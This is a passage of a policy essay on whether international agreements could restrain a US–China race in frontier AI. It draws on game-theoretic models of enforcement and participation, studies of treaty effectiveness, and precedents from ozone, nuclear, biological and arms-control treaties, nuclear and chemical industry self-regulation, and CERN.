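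Negotiation can also change what a government believes its interests are. Before the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department had to clear its position with the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several others. Chayes and Chayes regard this as a learning process, in which officials sometimes discover interests they had not recognised. In the race game, a government that raised its estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% during technical talks would move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance problem without anyone paying or threatening it.

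Scholars disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most. Rationalists such as Thomas Schelling and James Fearon assume that states weigh benefits against drawbacks, so an agreement lasts only while keeping it benefits them. Chayes and Chayes instead assume that states tend to comply. Officials have too little time to recalculate every obligation, so they follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case against it. States have also helped to shape the treaties they sign, and they feel obliged to obey them. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove either assumption from the record. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to count its compliance against its violations.

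Chayes and Chayes's account seems right for routine duties, such as sending in incident reports, which officials carry out without asking the head of government each time. It's less convincing for restraint at the frontier, because a decision that might settle the balance of power would go to leaders, who would weigh the costs and benefits afresh. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states may deliberately violate agreements, especially when circumstances have changed greatly since the agreement was made.

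### When the game repeats

Rationalists do not need a world government to explain cooperation, because states meet again. Let the 5% game recur every period with a new prize, and assume that a disaster is costly but does not end the series. Each state is careful as long as the other has been, and after any breach both rush for ever. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Keeping the agreement brings 50 every period, while a cheat gets 75 once and 25 from then on. Keeping it is at least as good if

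50/(1 − δ) ≥ 75 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (75 − 50)/(75 − 25) = 0.5.

If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the cheat collects 75 four times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.84. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a general version in continuous time. Let r be the yearly discount rate and Δ the number of years before the other side detects a breach and responds. With the payoffs used here, his condition is

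rΔ ≤ ln[(75 − 25)/(75 − 50)] = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

A state that discounts the future at 10% a year would keep an agreement even if others took almost seven years to detect cheating. But discounting also includes the chance that the race will soon be over. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody wins for good, even a perfectly patient state will keep the agreement only if others would catch it cheating within a year.

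Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms gains more by breaking the agreement. A pause that froze an American lead would give China the worse terms.

The argument depends on the victim being able to hurt the cheat afterwards. Let x be what the cheat gets in each period once the other side has responded. The condition is then δ ≥ 25/(75 − x), so the minimum discount factor is 0.5 when x is 25 and 0.71 when x is 40. When x reaches 50, no discount factor below 1 is high enough, because the punished cheat does as well as a state that kept its word. This is what happens if one breach wins a permanent lead. Above 50, patience makes cheating more attractive, since a patient state puts more value on a lasting advantage. Repetition can therefore support the exchange of test results or incident reports,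 which goes on year after year, but not a promise to stop just short of a decisive weapon. An agreement on restraint would have to take effect early, before a single breach could give a state such a weapon.

Barrett also requires that the punishers would not want to call off the punishment. After a breach, both states would do better by forgiving and returning to 50 each than by rushing forever at 25 each, so a cheat that foresees this has little reason to fear the punishment. In the race game, the cheat could instead make amends by being careful for one period while its rival rushes. The rival gets 75 in that period, so it has no wish to forgive early. The cheat gets −25, which it will accept if δ is at least two-thirds, a stricter condition than the 0.5 threshold. A great power seems unlikely to hold back while a rival overtakes it, but it might give up something else of similar value.

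### Choosing which deal to enforce

Many different treaties could leave both sides better off than none, and states have to settle on one of them before they can enforce anything. In Fearon's model, two states hold out over two possible deals until one gives way. Let cooperation be worth 1 a year in total, let g be the difference for each state between its better and its worse deal, and let c₁ and c₂ be what each loses per year without an agreement. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

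g / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)].

Suppose two states must choose between a 70:30 split and a 30:70 split, so that g is 0.4, and each loses 0.2 a year while it waits. The expected delay is four years at a discount rate of 10% and eight years at 5%. More patient states are more likely to keep an agreement, but they also take longer to reach one because they place more value on the better terms they would get in future years. Negotiators who believed that an AI treaty would fix the distribution of power for decades would therefore have good reason to hold out for better terms.

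Fearon also notes that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect any deal to be unenforceable. A lack of serious negotiation over frontier AI could therefore reflect doubts about verification as much as indifference to the danger.

### How many states will join?

With more than two states, each can also stay outside and let the others contribute. No treaty can compel a state to sign, so Barrett looks for self-enforcing agreements, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a simple case of his model, a state gives up 10 to contribute, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, 3. Members choose together what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

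With 20 states, each contribution gives every state a benefit of 3, or 60 in total, and costs the contributor 10. If every state contributed, each would gain 60 − 10 = 50, or 1,000 in total. If only k states contribute, each of them gains 3k − 10, so three members would lose 1 each and four would gain 2 each. A treaty with four members is stable. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing to contribute, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. No fifth state wants to join, because it gets 12 outside without contributing and would get only 5 inside. The four members gain 8 between them and the sixteen outsiders gain 192, so the treaty achieves 200 of the possible 1,000.

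In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit to each state. The table shows two other cases.

| States | Cost of contributing | Benefit to each state | Members | Gain achieved | Gain possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.52 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The second row illustrates Barrett's most pessimistic result. All 20 states join only when contributions are barely worth making, because then if any state left, the rest would stop contributing. When there is more to gain, a small group will keep contributing on its own, and the other states can rely on it.

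Restraint in frontier AI development looks more like the two-state case, at least while only the United States and China have authority over the leading developers. It needs both states, and neither can expect the other to hold back alone. If one left the agreement, the other would have reason to resume racing, so its threat to do so is believable. But Barrett's model assumes that states are identical and that their contributions add up. If one reckless developer can undo everyone else's caution, a third capable state outside the treaty benefits for free and may also remove the members' reason to hold back. Restraint would therefore be much harder to organise if the capability spread to ten or twenty countries. Safety research is closer to the first row, since a few rich states can pay for it while the rest read the results.

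### Does good compliance mean deep cooperation?

States appear to keep most of their treaties, and scholars of the "managerial" school, including Chayes and Chayes, conclude that punishment has little to do with it. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected change, and they recommend transparency, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) objects that states choose which promises to make, so a good record may reflect easy promises, just as a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

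They measure difficulty by depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper promises are more tempting to break, so they need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period trade war can protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%.

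Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. In trade, where commitments did deepen, enforcement grew with them. Under the old rules either party to a dispute could block retaliation, whereas the World Trade Organization authorises it automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, which made large cuts with little provision for enforcement, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened without those treaties. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement have together.

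Chayes and Chayes had already replied in part. States that doubt others will comply may settle for a looser text, but this can be "the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". Officials develop routines, treaties gain stricter annexes, and governments may come to see their interests differently. A shallow agreement may therefore lead to a deeper one, though this is not guaranteed.

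Barrett thinks both sides overlook the difference between breaking a treaty and never joining it. He assumed that every state keeps its word and found that deep cooperation among many states still failed, because staying out was more attractive. A member that cheats can do no worse than behave like an outsider, so in his basic model a treaty that deters states from leaving also deters them from cheating. These results support Chayes and Chayes on compliance and Downs and colleagues on depth.

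A record of compliance in AI needs the same scrutiny. If a developer promises to test models that it would have tested anyway for its customers' sake before release, it will keep the promise perfectly without making anyone safer. Modest terms can still be worthwhile if they attract more members. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a group whose members cooperate only partly can be large and grow over time. That favours wide, undemanding agreements for incident reports, where each extra reporter adds information. A demanding agreement among the few states that could do the damage would be better for restraint.

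### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe can help enforce an agreement. If everyone knows the point at which the catastrophe strikes, and avoiding it is worth far more than the sacrifices required, a state whose breach would trigger it harms itself by cheating. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement".

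Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost additional money. Each student first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute. Ten groups played under each of four conditions.

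| Threshold | Loss per person | Average pledge per person | Average contribution per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. The payoffs explain why. When the threshold was known to be 150 and the other nine students gave 15 chips each, the tenth could spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid a personal loss of €15. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional expensive chip within that range improved the odds of avoiding the loss by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the ordinary return of €0.05. The group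 gained €2, but the student who bought the chip paid €1 and got back only €0.20.

Most students in the last two conditions gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. The two failures in the first condition each happened because a single person gave far less than promised. One unreliable party can therefore cause a group to fail even when the danger is well understood.

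The amount of uncertainty matters too. In a follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible tipping points is narrow and collapses when the range exceeds a certain width. With the payoffs of the first experiment, that width would be about 16 chips, because an expensive chip then pays for itself.

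The comparison with AI is uncomfortable because developers and governments do not know at what level of capability an AI system would become uncontrollable. Suppose danger begins somewhere in the next 100 steps of progress, with each step equally likely, and that every state would lose 500 in the disaster. Each step taken then adds one percentage point to the risk, an expected loss of 5 for each state. A state that considers only itself takes any step worth more than 5 to it. Two states acting together would count both their losses and refuse steps worth less than 10, and ten states would refuse steps worth less than 50. The gap between private and common interest is much smaller for two states than for ten, which gives frontier AI better prospects than the Magdeburg groups had. Rivalry worsens those prospects, because part of what one state gains from a step is the other's loss.

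Research could help by narrowing the range. If tests placed the danger within ten particular steps, each of those steps would carry an expected loss of 50 for the state that took it, and far fewer steps would be tempting. Everyone in the laboratory knew the range and the odds, but governments disagree about both, and some doubt that there is any danger.

The parties could agree on a capability threshold, a measured level at which certain duties begin, even without knowing where the real danger lies. Everyone would then know the threshold, but crossing it would not in itself cause a catastrophe. A developer that went slightly over would probably suffer nothing unless the other parties punished it, whereas in the experiment the catastrophe itself was the punishment. The students played for real money only once and could not punish each other, so their failure does not show that an agreed threshold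 must fail when parties can watch each other and respond.

### Waiting for others, paying them and linking issues

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states, or certain named states, have joined. It suits an assurance problem such as the race at a 20% risk, where a state that is careful alone expects to lose 100. If the clause required both states to ratify, neither would be bound before the other, but either could still cheat afterwards.

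In the 20-state example, a clause that cancels the treaty unless all 20 states join would be hard to believe. If states did believe it, each would join, because it would get 50 as a member and 0 if it refused. But if nineteen had signed and the last one declined, the nineteen would still get 47 each by going ahead without it, so they would be worse off abandoning the treaty. The last state knows this and can safely refuse. For frontier AI, a clause requiring both the United States and China to join would be more believable, since neither has much to gain from holding back without the other.

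Side payments compensate states that would otherwise stay out. In the same example, a fifth member would lose 7 by joining, while the original four would gain 12 between them. If each of the four paid it 2, all five would be better off. But then one of the original four could leave and receive 12 without contributing, as long as the others stayed. Payments that attract a new member therefore give the existing members more reason to leave, unless they have already committed to staying. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes a refunding scheme meant to solve this by giving members a reason to join, stay and cut emissions as agreed.

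In an AI race, the most useful transfer might be a share of the prize. If the winner had to give the loser more than a quarter of it, then at a 5% risk, rushing alone would bring less than being careful. But the winner would have to honour this promise after the race, when a state with a decisive lead could keep everything. Sharing is more credible if it happens during the race, for example through joint ownership of research or regular access to advanced systems.

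Parties can link an AI agreement to something else they value, such as trade. If each state also gains 30 per period from trade that would end after a breach, a state that cheats gives up 80 in each later period and keeps only the 25 from its lead. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain the agreement falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. Even if the lead were worth 50 in every later period, which would make an unlinked agreement impossible, a discount factor of about 0.45 would sustain the linked one. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, whose restrictions on trade with non-members made it worthwhile for countries to join as long as others did.

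Linking an agreement to trade has limits. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from a simple model that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each country takes part only if it expects the others to. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. Ending trade also hurts the country that ends it, and if the United States and China stopped trading, both would lose a lot. The threat to end trade therefore deters a breach only if the country making it would rather bear that loss than overlook the breach.

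## What do earlier treaties and industry bodies show?

### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, pooled the quantitative research on what treaties achieve and found that agreements on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. They found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields they examined: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security.

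In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes how his team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects. They left out treaties between only two countries. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says that the analysis covered 53 of them and that only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

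The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They had planned the main comparisons in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which left them less room to pick comparisons that happened to give striking results.

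Researchers have looked at four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement through sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that new treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five, which would suit an agreement on restraint at the AI frontier better than a worldwide reporting system.

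Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. The likely reason, according to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, is that they exchange one country's concessions for another's. If a country raises a barrier, its partner can raise one too. A government that breaks a human rights treaty by mistreating its own citizens takes nothing from the other parties, so they can't retaliate in kind. In disarmament, every state has an interest in the others' compliance, which is why independent inspection matters so much. AI restraint resembles disarmament, but exchanging test results is closer to trade, because states can withhold their results from a state that stops sharing its own.

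States choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to tell what a treaty caused. Scholars dispute whether treaties change states' behaviour or merely attract states that would have behaved that way regardless, and *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can do both. The same doubt applies to enforcement, because governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, smaller ones when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the negotiations themselves may change how governments act, much as Chayes and Chayes argued, but a government may also sign when it has already decided to change.

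A high Z-statistic can reflect plentiful data more than a powerful treaty. An effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 has a Z-statistic of 5, while an effect ten times as large with a standard error of 1 has a Z-statistic of 1. A lack of significant results also does not prove that treaties failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade have either not worked or lacked rigorous study.

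The study has two further limits when applied to AI. Its sample excludes two-party treaties, including the American-Soviet arms control agreements, the nearest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. And researchers can estimate a treaty's effect on child labour because they have figures for many countries and years, but they would have no comparable data for a treaty that prevents a single catastrophe. The study is good evidence against assuming that a signed treaty will work, but much weaker evidence about which AI treaty would.

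Case studies can show more of how an agreement succeeds or fails. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 articles and drew out conditions for success that the Z-statistics do not capture, among them attention to implementation, credible leadership and tools other than rules. Four well-known agreements between states differ in most of the respects that matter for AI:

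| Agreement | Shared good | Who had to take part | What others could check | What a breach could bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | An intact ozone layer | Every country that made the chemicals or might start to | Yearly data on production and trade, and the air itself | Loss of trade and other treaty privileges |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Fewer nuclear-armed states | Every state able to build a bomb | Declared nuclear material, and later some undeclared sites | Referral to the UN Security Council |
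| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A world without germ weapons | Every state with capable laboratories | Almost nothing | A complaint to the Security Council |
| US–Soviet arms treaties (from 1972) | Stability between two rivals | Two states | Launchers and radars visible to satellites, and later missile factories | A build-up by the other side |

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the world has phased out 98% of these substances. Every UN member state has joined.

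The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used most of the devices that theorists recommend. The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the treaty limited trade with non-members to stop factories from moving to countries outside it. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid for new equipment. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed to create the fund.

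The parties to the Montreal Protocol also planned for the science to change. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes how each party reports its data every year, and how the parties must review the controls at least every four years, after expert panels have assessed them. The parties can vote to tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the vote binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to change a capability threshold, though four years between reviews would be far too long.

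Scientists could check compliance with the CFC ban by sampling the atmosphere, which no government controlled. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, although all production should have ended by 2010. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it releases no gas they can sample.

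The Montreal Protocol shows that states can bind private companies, in this case CFC producers, by treaty and then by national law. But the biggest producers could earn money from substitutes, while an AI developer told to stop at a threshold has no harmless product of equal value to sell. The ozone layer can also be protected despite some cheating, but restraint on AI may be a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone is only as safe as the least restrained developer allows.

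### Nuclear weapons and their inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, while all other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate on disarmament, and all members were to have access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out checks, called safeguards, that members without weapons do not divert nuclear material from civilian use.

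In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty is not the only reason the number is low, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb.

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared there, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers. The IAEA responded to this gap in its safeguards with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples, but only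 in states that accept it.

In North Korea, inspectors did find signs of a violation. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had extracted plutonium more often than it claimed. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and reactors, but that deal broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had thirteen years between the refusal and the test, but could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it.

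*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, notes that many international bodies cannot enforce their rules directly and may have to rely on others. The IAEA depends for enforcement on the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI inspectorate that reported to the Council could embarrass either country, but either could block the Council from punishing it. This is a serious weakness in proposals to copy the IAEA for frontier AI.

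Nuclear technology is dual-use, like AI, because the same plants can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and producing either in weapons-usable form takes large, specialised facilities. A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them in hours without the original going missing. The unequal bargain would also be hard to repeat for AI. If the United States and China kept their frontier models while everyone else accepted limits, the agreement would not restrain the two states best placed to cause the danger.

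### A ban without inspectors

The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned every member from developing, making or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspection body. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the United States, had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. The programme's scale became known only when defectors revealed it, and President Yeltsin admitted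 the breach only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. If the Soviet leadership believed this too, it faced something like an assurance problem. The American renunciation was genuine, but the treaty gave Moscow no way to verify it. A developer or government that halted dangerous AI work might likewise fail to convince its rivals if it didn't let them check.

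States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk. The equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and research on defending against a pathogen may involve much the same experiments as research on spreading it.

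AI development would be hard to inspect too. From outside a data centre, a dangerous training run may look like a harmless one, and developers would have strong commercial reasons to keep inspectors away from their code. But frontier training needs very large buildings and a great deal of electricity, whereas a germ weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary factory. Most armies saw little use for biological weapons, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. Frontier AI, by contrast, already earns its developers money, and many officials expect it to decide military power.

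### Two rivals counting missiles

The first American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons, signed in 1972, restricted missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither side would have let the other's inspectors into its bases, so both relied on satellites to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission met in private to deal with suspicious activity.

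The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the freeze did not limit warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. A cap on the compute used to train an AI model could have a similar effect. Developers would put more effort into better algorithms, or into letting a finished model use more compute on each task, and capability might keep rising under the cap.

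In at least one case, a state corrected a breach after it was detected. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of the Soviet Union, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence prohibited it. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989, then admitted it and dismantled the radar. Trust between the two countries had grown by then. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a factory on the other's territory.

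These agreements worked without a higher authority because a state that cheated could not win quickly. Building a missile force took years, and satellites gave the other side time to respond, which is the condition in Fearon's model. A lead in AI might grow much faster. AI models, unlike missile silos, can also be stolen.

The treaties did not last, either. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. In 2019 it left the 1987 treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

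Of the four state cases, this one is the closest match for restraint and stability in AI. Two powers mattered most, each feared the other's progress, and each could respond to a breach. But the governments owned the missiles, so Washington did not have to persuade a private company with shareholders and foreign customers to give up its best product. And no third country could have caught up with the superpowers in a few years by copying their published work.

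### Operators hostage to one another

Companies sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new safety body, and that the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

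US nuclear power companies supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they had realised that an accident at any plant would hurt them all, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has belonged to INPO from the beginning. INPO had 27 members when the commission wrote the report.

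INPO sets performance standards, and experienced operators from other companies help inspect each plant. The chief executives meet privately once a year and see their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The companies risk money as well as embarrassment, because American law obliges the owners of all other reactors to help pay for the damage if one has a serious accident. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

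Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged the institute a surprising success. His evidence is the history of one industry, and the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. The system has also failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

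### Chemical companies and a code of conduct

The chemical industry had a comparable shock in 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted an environmental code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

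The code has ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it does not specify how much pollution a company must cut. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

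King and Lenox tested whether the code worked. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The comparison took three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its danger. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
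2. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions.
3. They combined these scores for each firm, giving more weight to its larger facilities, and measured how the result changed from one year to the next.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as Olson's theory would predict, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection. The firms with the worst records have the most to gain from a membership that signals good conduct.

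Members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that the code improved companies' record on toxic emissions, though it does not prove that the code made companies worse. It did not test worker safety or emergency planning, which the code also covers.

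The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. After 1990, non-members sped up their reductions but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. A code meant to relieve public pressure can thus protect its members while shifting that pressure to outsiders.

King and Lenox also explain why the two industries might have fared so differently. INPO had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could shut a plant down. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The chemical companies, by contrast, were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which an association can improve by advertising as well as by reducing pollution. King and Lenox conclude that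 self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

Frontier AI resembles both industries in some ways. It has few leading developers, and an accident at one could lead to strict rules for all of them, so each depends to some extent on the others' safety. Yet they compete much harder than electric utilities, and a developer that shared a safety problem with its rivals might also reveal how its next model worked. When a presidential commission considered an INPO for offshore oil after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman William Reilly said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. If INPO was effective because of the NRC's power, a similar body for AI would also need a strong regulator alongside it.

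Outsiders would also need something to measure. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's failings only because a law required every sizeable plant to publish comparable figures, and they note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers can count their models' errors on a test, but there is no agreed unit for how close a model came to causing a disaster.

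### What a joint laboratory can share

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, exists to do research rather than to restrain anyone. Its members pay roughly according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results public.

CERN pools money, machines and skilled people very well. The United States began building its own, larger accelerator in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent, and the country later helped pay for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. CERN also lets scientists check one another's work. Two separate teams using different detectors found the Higgs boson in 2012, so each could compare its result with the other's. A joint AI laboratory could have separate teams check safety tests in the same way, and could give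 researchers from poorer countries access to compute they could not afford.

CERN can share its results easily because they threaten nobody. Knowing the mass of the Higgs boson gives no member an advantage in war and gives little in business. If a joint laboratory trained frontier AI models, every member might want to keep them for itself, and publishing them could give anyone a dangerous tool. The laboratory could more safely publish methods for testing models, except where those methods also advanced capabilities.

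Political conflict can disrupt cooperation even on harmless science, as when CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would have to withstand worse disputes over more valuable results. CERN's members also remain free to run accelerators at home. A joint AI laboratory on that model could supply the "best-shot" part of safety research, where one successful effort is enough for everyone, but developers elsewhere could keep racing to build more powerful systems.

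## What have governments agreed and built so far?

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may become. By 4 December 2026, governments had signed declarations, commissioned scientific reports, compared their test methods and agreed on a channel for warnings between the United States and China. The table lists the main results and their latest status.

| Instrument or body | Members | Good supplied | Legal force | Checks | US and China |
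|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations (2023 to 2026) | 28 countries and the EU at the first summit, more later | A shared view of the risks | None | None | Both signed in 2023 and 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report (latest edition February 2026) | Experts from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Knowledge | None | Experts review drafts | China backed the 2026 edition, the US did not |
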